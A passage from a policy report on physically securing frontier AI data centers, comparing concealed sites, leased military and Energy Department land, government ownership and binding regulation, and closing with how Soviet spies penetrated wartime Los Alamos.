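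Cooling equipment is the main visible sign of a data center. A site of about 10 megawatts can fit into a building of 2,000 square meters, but few American commercial buildings of that size have cooling towers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that satellite images may still not show whether a data center is used for AI. That uncertainty does little to protect a gigawatt campus, because few other data centers are so large.

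Thermal images can also show whether the equipment is running, and even private groups can use them. In 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the gas turbines at the first Colossus site in Memphis, photographed the site from the air and counted 35 turbines. Its thermal images showed that most were running. A developer that generates its own power to stay out of a utility's records may therefore make its site easier to see.

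An industrial area near a city offers better cover than a desert. Teague and colleagues think it would be easier to disguise a data center as an ordinary factory than to build it underwater, because trucks and workers would attract little attention. Some other businesses, such as cryptocurrency mines, also use a lot of electricity around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite US government data on 137 American mines, the largest of which can use up to 500 megawatts.

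This kind of disguise works better for smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A facility at the upper end would use around 150 megawatts, roughly a tenth of what the largest sites need. A developer might hide a backup copy of its weights or a small research cluster that way, but probably not its main training site.

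A working cluster is harder to detect at sea than on land. Teague and colleagues found that satellites would probably not detect the heat from 150 to 200 megawatts of computing in deep or fast-moving coastal water. Building the cluster would be much harder to hide, because only about 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables.

Maintenance would be the biggest obstacle to running a cluster underwater. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If failures rose in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour. A technician on land can often replug a cable or replace a part, but the owner of an underwater cluster would need enough spare equipment to work around each failure, or would have to raise a sealed capsule. It can also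 be hard to identify an attacker at sea, as it was after explosions damaged the Nord Stream gas pipelines in 2022.

Hiding a site also makes it harder to protect in other ways. A cluster disguised as an ordinary factory can't have half a kilometer of empty land, a large armed guard force and shielded entrances without attracting attention. If an employee reveals what is inside, the developer is left with a lightly guarded cluster that it cannot move.

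## What protection does a military base or other government land add?

A developer that can't hide its cluster could instead build it on land the government already controls. A military base can offer open ground, armed police and legal powers against drones, which a company can't easily get elsewhere. But the US government has mostly offered just the land, and its published terms make the developer largely responsible for the fence and guards. A cluster on a base could therefore end up little better protected than one outside it.

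### How the leases work

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to speed up permits for data centers. It instructed the military to "identify suitable sites on military installations" and lease land there to private developers, according to In These Times' *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom*. An older law already let the armed forces lease land that they want to keep but aren't fully using. That law requires the tenant to provide at least fair market value in return, according to the U.S. Air Force's request for lease proposals.

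The Air Force wants to be paid in cash, according to the property-data company CoStar. The Army will instead receive a share of each data center's computing power for AI-driven weapons and decision-making systems, The Washington Times (2026) reports.

The government is only the landlord. In its January 2026 request for proposals, the U.S. Army (2026) made the tenant responsible for designing, financing, building, owning, operating and eventually removing the data center. According to *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land*, by Perkins Coie lawyers (Doran, Morton and colleagues, 2026), the leases can last up to 50 years. They give the agency a right to inspect the property and require the tenant to restore the land at the end.

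A right to inspect is useful, but it doesn't set a security standard. Doran and colleagues associate contracts in which the government is a customer with detailed security requirements, such as cybersecurity certification, incident reporting and audits. A company that only rents land from the government might not have to meet them.

### The Army and Air Force sites

In March 2026, the Army chose companies to build data centers at two of its sites (U.S. Army, *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*, 2026). The investment firm Carlyle would build at Fort Bliss, beside El Paso, Texas. CyrusOne, a data center company owned by KKR and BlackRock funds, would build at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Neither deal was final then, but *In These Times* reports that the Army has since leased the Fort Bliss land to Carlyle.

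Dugway is an hour's drive from the nearest community (Myers 2026, *The Army wants to build a better data center*) and about 75 miles from Salt Lake City (Bisnow, *Army Taps KKR And Carlyle For $4B Of Data Centers*). The Fort Bliss site, by contrast, is next to the base's outer fence and to people's homes. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Carlyle would use most of the capacity for its own business, while the military would have a more secure section.

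The Army also considered land at Fort Hood in Texas and Fort Bragg in North Carolina. The Fort Hood parcel is within half a mile of homes and businesses, and several Fort Bragg parcels are within half a mile of civilian housing (Nieberg, 2026, *Army plans to host new commercial data centers*). Even on a very large base, the land offered to a developer can be near the edge.

The Army was again offering both bases in November 2026, along with seven others. This time it wants power plants, preferably with data centers beside them, and will reject proposals for a data center alone (Cook, 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*). The leases would last 25 years, with a possible extension, and companies have until January 18, 2027 to apply.

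The Air Force first offered to lease base land for private AI data centers in October 2025, at Arnold in Tennessee, Edwards in California, Davis-Monthan in Arizona, Robins in Georgia and Joint Base McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey. Each project had to be worth more than $500 million, according to AVweb's *Air Force to Lease Base Land for Private AI Data Centers*. In April 2026, the Air Force invited companies to build up to 12 data centers on three bases in Alaska, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Invites AI Firms to Build up to 12 Data Centers*. Developers declined to bid for the Arnold land by the May 2026 deadline, according to Miller's *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal*, which doesn't give their reasons.

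### The Energy Department sites

In April 2025, the Department of Energy listed 16 of its sites that might suit AI data centers, including nuclear weapons plants and national laboratories. Its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) names "secure locations" among the sites' possible advantages, but also asks companies what physical security problems they foresee.

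Savannah River in South Carolina once produced plutonium for nuclear weapons. In July 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for those weapons, picked the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease there. The agency plans about two gigawatts of generation on the site, starting with natural gas and moving to nuclear power (NNSA, 2026). The lease still depends on safety and security evaluations and other approvals.

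Paducah in Kentucky and Portsmouth in Ohio are former uranium enrichment plants. Brookfield, another investment firm, would develop and run the Paducah data center as part of a project worth more than $100 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). The Paducah plant shut down in 2013, and the department expects the cleanup to last until 2065, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). A developer there probably won't have the kind of guard force that protects a working weapons plant.

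In October 2025, the Department of Energy asked for proposals for Oak Ridge, Tennessee, but it turned down the ones it received. In Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, a spokesman gave no security reason for the decision and said the department was concentrating on Portsmouth and Paducah for now but had not ruled out Oak Ridge.

| Site | Land | Planned data center | Latest reported status | Source |
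|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Bliss | 1,384 acres | About 100 megawatts in 2027 and 3 gigawatts by 2029 | Carlyle chosen in March 2026; lease since reported | U.S. Army, The Texas Tribune, In These Times |
| Dugway | 1,201 acres | 1 gigawatt, starting in fiscal year 2029 | CyrusOne chosen in March 2026, lease not final | U.S. Army, Bisnow |
| Five Air Force bases | About 3,100 acres, more than 2,100 of them at Edwards | At least 100 megawatts each | No bids for Arnold by May 2026 | AVweb, Miller |
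| Savannah River | Part of the federal site | 1 gigawatt | In lease negotiations from July 2026 | NNSA |
| Paducah | Part of about 3,550 acres | 1.8 gigawatts, complete in 2031 | Lease unsigned in August 2026 | Department of Energy, ABC News, Pounds |
| Portsmouth | Part of the former uranium plant | Billed by the department as the world's largest AI data center | Announced in March 2026, lease unsigned in August | ABC News, Pounds |
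| Oak Ridge | Parcels of 95 and 150 acres | None for now | Proposals turned down by August 2026 | Pounds |

### Who guards the data center?

Maj. Gen. Curtis Taylor, who commands Fort Bliss, told The Texas Tribune that it made sense to put the servers on military installations like his because "we have to protect those servers." The lease terms support that argument much less than one might expect.

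The Army's terms require the developer to provide its own perimeter fence, police and fire protection, according to Strategic Partnerships, a consulting firm that follows government contracts. When the Army offered land for power plants at seven other bases, security was also among the tenant's responsibilities, according to Govly, a contracting platform.

The U.S. Air Force intends to keep the data centers separate from its bases. Its *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* says the Air Force expects them to serve mainly commercial customers, and doesn't promise that the Air Force will use them. The Air Force also plans to "move the fence" where feasible, so that builders and staff can reach the data center without passing through base security. They would have to meet the base's security requirements only where a separate entrance isn't possible.

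The checks required to enter a military base might not add much protection against a spy. They mostly look for criminal records and links to terrorism, and are far less thorough than the investigation for a security clearance. A skilled technician working for a foreign intelligence service could have a clean record.

Neither the Air Force's answers nor Doran and colleagues' overview mentions protection against drones. A signed lease could add it, along with a maximum response time and stricter vetting. Fort Bliss seems the most likely place for such terms because the Army expects to use part of the data center. But as of May 2026, Army representatives had indicated that they had not completed their assessments of terrorism and force protection, according to Escobar (2026), the member of Congress for El Paso. Escobar asked the Army for a classified briefing on the threats.

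### Does a base provide a buffer?

Land around the parcel could be the most reliable benefit, if the military controls it. Suppose that the 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, or 5.6 square kilometers, formed a square with sides of 2.37 kilometers. On private land with neighbors all around, an owner who wanted a buffer of half a kilometer inside the property line would have this much left to build on:

(2.37 − 1)² ≈ 1.9 square kilometers

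That is only a third of the parcel. If the public could approach from one side only, the owner would need the strip on just that side:

2.37 × (2.37 − 0.5) ≈ 4.4 square kilometers

The base would then more than double the usable land, but only if the developer leaves the strip on the public side empty. Escobar argues that the project will almost certainly fill most of the parcel, and urged the Army to consider a site farther from the fence. Fort Bliss covers more land than Rhode Island, but the Army had replied that sites deeper inside the base could interfere with training and testing.

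Other bases are likely to have the same conflict, because they keep their most isolated land for uses such as firing ranges and give developers what they can spare. The Oak Ridge parcels were so small that keeping a half-kilometer strip clear inside the boundary would have left no room for buildings.

Dugway looks better on this measure because the base itself is remote, though it has the usual drawbacks of a remote site. At any of these places, the power supply may still be outside the protected land. For example, Edwards Air Force Base's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?* lists a high-voltage substation just outside the fence.

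### Would the base's forces respond?

Most soldiers on an American base do not serve as guards. They are unarmed during ordinary work, and the Army keeps their weapons locked up. An alarm would normally go to the military and civilian police on duty, who might be many kilometers away and have the rest of the base to protect.

For a five-minute response, the developer would still need guards on its own campus. Base police could be valuable as reinforcements, provided that they arrive in time. At the invented site described earlier, guards who arrive within five minutes have a 0.92 chance of interrupting the intruders. Suppose that they then have a 0.6 chance of stopping them:

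0.92 × 0.6 ≈ 0.55

If base police also arrived within five minutes and raised that second chance to 0.9, the result would be about 0.83. If they took 15 minutes, they would arrive after saboteurs had finished, and the result would stay at 0.55. A promise of military support therefore adds little protection unless it includes a response time that somebody tests. The lease would also have to settle whether base police may enter a private company's data halls without waiting for permission.

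Guards at a nuclear weapons site have a first duty to protect the weapons or nuclear material, so they might have to stay there during an attack on the data center in case the attack is a diversion. A developer at Savannah River could benefit from having a trained armed force nearby but should not assume that it will be available to help.

### Powers against drones

A private owner in the United States can watch for drones but generally can't jam them or shoot them down. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so destroying one can be a crime, and a separate law bans jamming. Section 130i of Title 10 of the US Code allows the Defense Department to track, seize, disable or destroy drones that threaten a facility, if the facility serves certain military missions and the department has designated it for protection. The Energy Department has a narrower power for some of its nuclear facilities.

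Standing on federal land doesn't automatically qualify a private data center for military protection against drones. The Fort Bliss data center has a better case than one on an Air Force site with no military customers, because the military plans to use part of it. A base could also act against a drone that threatened the base itself, which would incidentally help protect a neighboring data center. The advantage over private land has shrunk since December 2025, when Congress gave limited counter-drone powers to trained state and local police.

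Legal power is also useless without the right equipment and people ready to use it. In December 2023, unidentified drones flew over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia on 17 days, and the Air Force did not bring any down. Langley is home to some of the country's most advanced fighter jets, so a cluster on rented land at a less important base might not be better protected.

Restricted airspace helps more modestly, by keeping lawful pilots out, which makes an intruder easier to recognize. It can't physically stop a drone, and it may not cover a parcel at the edge of a base.

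Few American bases have air defenses ready to stop missiles. Fort Bliss hosts Patriot air-defense units, but they are there to train and prepare for deployments. The Army has not said they would defend Carlyle's data center.

### What the base takes on

The data center also brings risks for the base. The Paducah project is expected to create about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones. A similar workforce at an active base would bring thousands of outside workers close to military equipment and operations. Defense One's *The Air Force wants to put private AI data centers* (2025) reported that the Air Force's plan had raised security questions. At Davis-Monthan, the U.S. Air Force's *Commercial Data Center RFI* proposed up to 620 acres south of the flightline, where workers might be able to see aircraft.

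Moving the fence reduces this risk by keeping the workers out of the rest of the base. But the base's gates then no longer protect the cluster, which removes much of the developer's reason to build there. If the fence stays where it is, the base must check thousands of builders, and delays at the gate could slow construction. The Air Force's preference for a separate entrance suggests that it cares more about protecting the base and avoiding delays than about guarding the cluster.

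Shared power could be a problem for the developer too. Where a developer proposes its own power source, the Air Force requires first claim on the electricity if the grid fails. The Army's November offer would require a developer to keep the base running for 14 days during a grid failure, according to *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Suppose a base needs 50 megawatts. That is 5% of the output of a one-gigawatt plant, which a large cluster could easily spare, but half the output of a 100-megawatt plant. Fuel would be a greater burden, since 14 days of power for this base would take about 4.2 million liters at the rate given earlier for diesel generators. The same stock would run a one-gigawatt cluster for only 17 hours, so meeting the Army's requirement would not by itself protect a training run from a long outage.

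At Fort Bliss, the local grid could not replace the data center's on-site power plant if the plant failed. The data center would need 3 gigawatts, while El Paso Electric has about 2.9 gigawatts of generating capacity for all its customers. As of April, the Army had not decided whether the project would connect to that grid.

### Does a base make the cluster a lawful target?

A cluster on a base, like any other data center, is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an object can make this contribution through its nature, location, purpose or use. The United States applies much the same test.

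| Ground | Meaning | A leased cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | The object is military by design, like a tank | Unlikely for a commercial data center |
| Location | The place itself matters to military operations, like a mountain pass | A plot on a base is probably not enough by itself |
| Purpose | The owner intends a military use in the future | Possible if the lease promises computing power to the Army |
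| Use | The object has a military use now | Likely once weapons or command systems run there |

Whether a cluster counts as civilian therefore depends more on its customers than on its location. A commercial cluster on Air Force land with no military users would have a fairly strong claim to be civilian. Clusters built under the Army's leases have a weaker claim, because the Army wants computing power for weapons and decision-making. A contract to supply that computing power would weaken the claim of a cluster outside a base about as much.

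Keeping military and commercial work in separate buildings might limit the damage to the developer's legal position. If the military used one building with its own power and cooling, an attacker would have less justification for hitting the rest of the campus. If both kinds of work ran on the same machines or depended on the same substation, they would be much harder to distinguish. The attacker would still have to weigh the expected harm to civilians, which would be greater at Fort Bliss than at Dugway.

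The power plant could become a target even if the cluster had no military customers. A plant that keeps a base operating when the grid fails contributes fairly directly to military action, so an attacker could argue for striking it. A strike that disabled the plant would also cut off electricity to the developer's machines.

The United States has long held that an economic object can be a lawful military target if it sustains an enemy's ability to fight. Many other governments and the International Committee of the Red Cross reject this view as too broad. An enemy that adopted the American view could try to justify attacking a major AI cluster by citing its importance to the economy, whether or not the cluster was on a base.

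Building a cluster away from a military base gives it little protection against a hostile state, as Iran's strikes on Amazon's commercial data centers showed. But a base is itself a military objective, so in a war an attack on the base could damage a cluster beside it, whoever the cluster's customers are.

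## Would a cluster owned and run by the government be more secure?

The US government could probably protect a frontier cluster against spies and armed intruders better than a company could on its own. Most of that advantage comes from powers such as granting security clearances and gathering intelligence, which the government could also use to protect a private site. Owning the cluster would give the government firmer control over the guards and staff. But government ownership would probably slow construction and drive away some researchers, and the government has often failed to keep its own secrets.

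### Four ways to own and run a cluster

A private cluster can operate under voluntary standards, as most frontier clusters do today, or under binding ones, as nuclear power plants do. Companies own and guard the plants, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can revoke their licenses.

In a third arrangement, the government owns the site and a contractor runs it, as a Honeywell subsidiary does at Sandia and other contractors do at the rest of the US nuclear weapons laboratories. In a fourth, the government owns and runs the site, as the National Security Agency (NSA) does with its data center in Utah, although contractors often work at such sites too.

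| Arrangement | Who vets staff | Who accredits the building | Who commands the guards | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, voluntary standards | The company | The company, or an assessor it hires | The company | The company and its investors |
| Private, binding standards | The company, sometimes with government checks | A regulator or approved assessor | The company, under the regulator's rules | The company, unless the government subsidizes it |
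| Government-owned, contractor-run | The government grants clearances; the contractor hires | The government department | Usually a contractor, under the department's rules | Taxpayers |
| Government-owned and run | The government | The government agency | The government | Taxpayers |

Government ownership doesn't guarantee good security. The 2012 break-in happened at Y-12, a government site guarded by contractors. The Energy Department could replace the contractor and set the rules, but it still depended on the people at the site to follow them.

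### What the government can do that a company can't

A company can check criminal records and call references, but it can't search intelligence files for an applicant's links to a foreign spy agency. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, suggests several ways for the government to help. The government could give full security clearances to AI staff in sensitive jobs, though only US citizens would qualify. It could also carry out parts of the clearance investigation without granting a clearance. This might cover foreigners but would need new legal authority. The simplest option is for a company to submit names and receive a pass or fail for each.

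Chemical plants once used a similar system to check staff against a terrorism watchlist, and it flagged at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. None of these options requires the government to own the cluster, but they would all add work to an already backlogged clearance system.

The government also knows more about what foreign states are planning. An industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government shares too much technical data that soon goes out of date, which companies can often get themselves, and too few broad assessments that could guide executives' decisions. A developer choosing a site especially needs these assessments, because land and shielding are hard to change later.

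The government has more legal power than a company to find and disrupt foreign spies, which is the work of counterintelligence. The FBI can tap a suspect's phone with a court order or run a double agent, while a company generally can't lawfully tap phones or break into a foreign spy agency's network. The FBI can use its powers to protect a private company, so they are a reason for close cooperation more than for government ownership.

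The case for government ownership is stronger on the use of force. In most states, private guards may use deadly force to protect people but not property, although Texas is a partial exception. Guards at nuclear weapons sites can arrest people under federal law, and the Energy Department's rules allow them to use deadly force to stop the theft or sabotage of a nuclear weapon. Those rules weren't written for AI chips, so the government would probably have to change them even for a cluster it owned. Congress could also give more power to guards at private clusters, as it has for some nuclear plants.

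### Gladstone's plan for a government-backed project

Harris and Harris propose a national project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at all tasks. Under their plan, the government would supervise and the leading AI companies would do the technical work. After speaking to officials from dozens of departments and agencies, they concluded that the Energy Department would probably have to oversee it.

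The Department of Energy knows how to run supercomputers and secure sites, but it has limited experience with the machines needed to train modern AI. El Capitan, its supercomputer at Livermore, became the world's fastest in 2024 and uses around 30 megawatts. Colossus 2 has about 40 times as much IT power.

Most of the energy, defense and security specialists Harris and Harris interviewed, including some inside the government, thought the government would be bad at running such a project day to day. Harris and Harris would therefore limit its role to high-level supervision and close monitoring of security, whether people can control the AI, and whether the people in charge are following the rules.

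Private investors would provide most of the money. The largest cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost 20% of the federal government's discretionary budget. Investors would profit from any models the project could safely sell, while the government would pay for security and oversight, which earn investors little.

Harris and Harris also want the government's share to come from funds that don't expire at the end of each year, so that a budget dispute can't freeze the project. Any cluster that depends on public money faces that risk. During the government shutdown in the fall of 2025, even the NNSA sent about 1,400 employees home.

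The project would build new data centers at isolated sites in the middle of the country. The data centers would need protection against destruction as well as theft, because an attacker who disabled the most secure one could force the project to move its work to a site that is easier to steal from. This is a good reason to keep a second secure site ready, whoever owns the first.

Harris and Harris's most contentious proposal is to combine the project with offensive operations against Chinese AI projects from the beginning. The special-forces and intelligence veterans they interviewed thought defenses alone would fail. Harris and Harris admit the operations could lead to escalation, but they expect China to steal from and sabotage any American company that gets close to superintelligence anyway. If that expectation is wrong, the operations could provoke the attacks they are supposed to prevent.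 Their evidence is mostly the judgment of their interviewees.

### Slower construction and fewer researchers

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) discusses what an AI version of the Manhattan Project would require, such as fortified data centers with armed guards, no outside network connections and carefully checked hardware. It considers people a more likely source of leaks than the buildings.

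A standard government background check can take months or years. By one measure that AI Frontiers cites, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers originally come from China, so the government might be unable to clear many of the people a project would want. Others might refuse to join. Dean Ball, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, said top engineers would choose a startup over living in "rural North Dakota".

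Harris and Harris are more optimistic. They think many of the best researchers see their work as a calling and would put up with surveillance and an inconvenient location. Nobody has tested whether enough researchers would accept those conditions. Harris and Harris also propose using faster private background checks and expanding a program that lets national laboratories give foreign specialists limited access to secret work.

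The problem is smaller if the government runs only the cluster. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's study of how to protect model weights, told AI Frontiers that most work at an AI company doesn't require direct access to the weights of its best model. A developer could therefore keep most of its researchers in ordinary offices while a small, cleared staff ran the machines. This would protect the weights better than the algorithmic secrets, which the researchers would still know.

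Construction could be a bigger obstacle. The NNSA planned to finish a new uranium processing plant at Y-12 by 2025 for no more than $6.5 billion. It later estimated that the plant would cost more than $10 billion and be finished in 2031. A data center is much simpler than a nuclear plant, so a government cluster would probably be delayed less, but private developers can build a campus on empty land and start running it in under two years. A secure cluster that opens three years late could contain outdated chips, and in the meantime the developer would have to train its models somewhere less secure.

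The government could save some time because federal projects are usually exempt from local zoning. It could also keep detailed plans of a secret site out of public records, which Harris and Harris see as a source of leaks. A private company on leased federal land might save some of that time too, but it can't rely on keeping its plans out of public records.

### The government's own breaches

Foreign attackers often breach even high-security government systems, as IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* acknowledges while arguing for a larger government role. Three well-known breaches involved things a government cluster would rely on.

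In 2013, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, copied a large number of the agency's classified documents and gave them to journalists, despite holding a Top Secret clearance. Afterward, according to AI Frontiers, the NSA began requiring two people to approve decisions involving sensitive data or high-risk tasks, and it watched its staff more closely for unusual behavior. A private developer can adopt two-person approval without the government's help, and the draft SL5 standard already includes it.

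In 2015, the Office of Personnel Management, which then managed most federal background checks, revealed that hackers had stolen records on 21.5 million people. American officials suspected China. The files listed relatives, debts and foreign contacts, which could help a spy agency decide whom to pressure. If the government vetted everyone with access to a frontier cluster, it would create similar files and have to protect them almost as well as it protects the model.

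In 2016, a CIA programmer copied many of the agency's hacking tools from an isolated network. The agency's internal review estimated that he took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The upper estimate is 17 times the size of the 2-terabyte model in the earlier example, and the lower is less than a tenth of its size. The CIA didn't notice the theft until WikiLeaks announced the leak about a year later, and the reviewers thought the agency might never have found out if the thief had given the tools to another state instead.

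The government has also shown how vulnerable its own networks are by attacking them. Mitch and colleagues describe an eight-month exercise in which a federal red team, which imitates real attackers, broke into a civilian agency's network and looked for ways to reach other systems. An AI company could benefit from the same kind of test, but the agency that ran this one cut its red-team staff in 2025.

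These breaches don't show that private companies are more secure, because counting known breaches is unfair to the government. Intelligence agencies face more capable spies than most companies do, and the public eventually learns about many of the agencies' worst failures, while companies can often keep theirs quiet. According to IAPS, OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it believed the attacker was acting alone.

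### Who controls the AI, and who wants to attack it?

If the project succeeded, a few people could control an extremely powerful technology. Harris and Harris worry that a political appointee in charge of it might gain more power than any previous leader. They would require several people to approve major decisions and let the project's overseers speak directly to researchers instead of relying on its leaders. They have the same worry about the heads of private AI companies, so keeping the cluster private wouldn't solve this problem.

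Secrecy makes oversight harder, because fewer outsiders can see what the project is doing. A government operator would also have to inspect itself unless Congress created a separate inspector. The Atomic Energy Commission had this conflict until the mid-1970s, because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress then abolished it and gave the regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A government cluster would need a similar separation between the people who want it running and those who can shut it down.

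A government cluster could also be a more tempting target. Harris and Harris expect a national project to push China to speed up its own work and try to slow the American project, though they think China is doing both anyway. But if a government announced a project to gain a decisive advantage over its rivals, those rivals would find it harder to believe the cluster was for ordinary business.

Some rivals might hesitate more before attacking government property, since that could look more like an attack on the state. This would probably deter theft less than sabotage, because states routinely spy on each other's governments.

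### Binding rules for private clusters

The government could impose security rules without taking over. Mitch and colleagues studied seven US security programs, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed 17 people from government, AI and cybersecurity. They then compared four approaches for AI developers:

| Approach | How it works | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
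|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | Congress creates a regulator for high-risk developers | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers must meet standards before federal agencies can use their models | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Companies agree on standards and outside auditors check them | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Companies choose their own measures and receive advice and intelligence | Low | Low | Light |

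These ratings are judgments, since nobody has tried the approaches on frontier AI. The mandatory version would generally aim for SL3 to SL4, even for the most powerful models. The federal-use version would require the equivalent of SL5 for models that handle Secret or Top Secret data. A developer could avoid that requirement by turning down the work.

The fines in the mandatory version might be too small to change behavior at a large cluster. In an example that Mitch and colleagues give, the worst violations would cost $10 million plus $5 million a day until the developer fixed the problem. Compare this with the cost of leaving the $31.2 billion Abilene campus idle, if the investment loses its value evenly over five years:

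$31.2 billion ÷ (5 × 365) ≈ $17 million per day

If the developer had to stop the machines for 30 days to make a repair, it would waste about $510 million, while 30 days of fines would cost $160 million. Paying the fines would be cheaper, so the regulator's power to suspend training would matter much more than the fines.

The rules would also have to apply to everyone responsible for the site. Mitch and colleagues propose regulating AI developers, with the strictest requirements for those that use the most computing power to train a model. But OpenAI doesn't own the chips it trains on at Abilene. OpenAI could comply only if its contracts gave it enough control over the guards, the buildings and the other companies' staff.

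IAPS also recommends a larger government role but would leave the data centers in private hands. It calls for a security standard for AI data centers, informed by advice from 21 security experts, that would start with current best practices and later add protection against attacks by states. NIST's 2026 draft is a step toward this, although it covers only the computing environment. IAPS also recommends that governments fund research into neglected defenses, collect reports of breaches and near misses, and move the production of key parts out of China.

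One argument for government ownership is that companies underinvest in security because they don't bear all the costs of a breach. Suppose a theft would cost a developer $5 billion and the rest of the country $20 billion, and that better shielding would cost $1 billion and reduce the chance of theft by ten percentage points. The shielding would reduce expected losses by $2.5 billion, but the developer's share of that would be only $500 million, so it would have little reason to pay for the shielding. A subsidy or a binding rule could correct this without the government buying the cluster.

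### Where private security may not be enough

Private developers may need the government's help to meet even the draft SL5 standard, which is written for them. Thiergart and colleagues ask companies to use a private version of the form that applicants for US security clearances fill out, but a company can check the answers only against sources it can lawfully use. The researchers suggest that vetting staff well enough might require a classified contract, an agreement to share information or a new law.

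They also leave open whether commercial encryption equipment is strong enough for the links between a developer's sites. The alternative is "Type 1" equipment, which the NSA certifies for classified information. The government controls its distribution, so a private developer can't simply buy it and might need a government sponsor.

State law could limit how closely a company watches its staff. Thiergart and colleagues question whether the monitoring they want is feasible in places with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois. This is an unusually direct link between a cluster's location and its protection against insiders, and a developer can take it into account without involving the federal government. California's privacy law would also affect a developer that put its cluster in Texas but kept its engineers in San Francisco.

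A government inspector, rather than the developer's own security officer, could also accredit the building. Inspection, better vetting and approved encryption would fill several of the gaps in private security while leaving the company in charge of the machines.

### What experts put first

In a 2026 ranking of ways to improve AI security, experts put several kinds of government help near the top. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) conducted five interviews and then held a workshop for 14 people from industry, government and civil society. Participants rated the importance of possible projects from 1 to 5. The researchers converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counted ten times as much as a 4.

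A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first, with an average of 46.89. This doesn't mean that everyone considered it essential. The average matches nine ratings in which four people gave it the top score:

(4 × 100 + 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0) ÷ 9 ≈ 46.89

Sharing intelligence about threats with AI companies came second at 46.75, and public-private partnerships to pay for expensive security measures came sixth at 38.5. All three need the government to act, but none requires it to own a cluster. Government help with background checks scored 24.2.

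Gekker and colleagues also ranked projects by cost-effectiveness. Seven more experts estimated the effort each would take, and the researchers counted how many groups were already working on it:

cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing projects + 1))

This formula gives higher scores to easy projects that few people are working on. A public collection of AI security guides came first with a score of 2.29, although its importance was only 8.75. The deterrence strategy scored 0.18. A developer with billions of dollars at stake should probably pay more attention to the importance ranking.

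The workshop was small, and the researchers found participants largely through their professional networks. Three authors work for Irregular, a company that tests AI security and could profit from some of the recommendations. They disclose this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias.

The experts rated 68 projects, but the table of scores lists only 20, and neither the choice of site nor government ownership of clusters is among them. The experts may have thought these questions mattered less, or nobody may have proposed them. The ranking is therefore better evidence that experts want the government to help AI companies than that they think clusters should stay privately owned.

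## Does an isolated site keep out spies among the staff?

An isolated site can't keep out a spy who already works there. Isolation can make it harder for a spy to meet foreign contacts and smuggle material out, but Soviet agents did both at the wartime laboratory in Los Alamos. Strict limits on what each person can access would probably protect a cluster better than isolation, and they work at any site.

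### How Los Alamos lost the bomb

In 1943, the US Army opened a secret laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, to design the first atomic bombs. It stood on a mesa about 35 miles from Santa Fe. Military police guarded the fences, censors read the mail, and staff could not tell their relatives where they lived. At least three of them still gave the Soviet Union information about the plutonium bomb:

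| Spy | How he got in | What he passed on | Where he passed it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist sent by Britain | Detailed descriptions of the bomb | Massachusetts and Santa Fe |
| Theodore Hall | Physicist recruited from Harvard at 18 | The principle of the bomb's design | New York and Albuquerque |
| David Greenglass | Machinist assigned by the Army | Sketches of parts made in his workshop | New York and Albuquerque |

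Each man got past the checks in a different way. Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, was already spying for the Soviet Union when he came to America, and the Americans relied on British assurances about him. Hall had no contact with Soviet intelligence when he arrived in January 1944. He volunteered to spy about nine months later, while on leave, because he feared an American monopoly on the bomb. Greenglass was a communist whose brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, ran a Soviet spy ring.

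The isolation of Los Alamos slowed Soviet spying but did not stop it. When Fuchs moved there from New York in August 1944, his courier, Harry Gold, lost touch with him for about six months. But staff could visit nearby towns and take leave, and a description of a bomb fits on a few sheets of paper. In June 1945, Gold collected documents from Fuchs in Santa Fe and from Greenglass in Albuquerque on consecutive days. The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in 1949, was a near copy of the American design.

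The isolation of Los Alamos may have helped the spies indirectly. Gen. Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, wanted people to know only what their own jobs required. But the scientists needed to solve problems together, and Groves was more willing to accept open discussion because the site was isolated. At a weekly colloquium, they could learn about work far from their own. Greenglass had no part in those discussions, and his sketches were much cruder than Fuchs's reports. A developer that moves its researchers to a remote site and then relaxes its limits on what each of them can learn could help spies in the same way.

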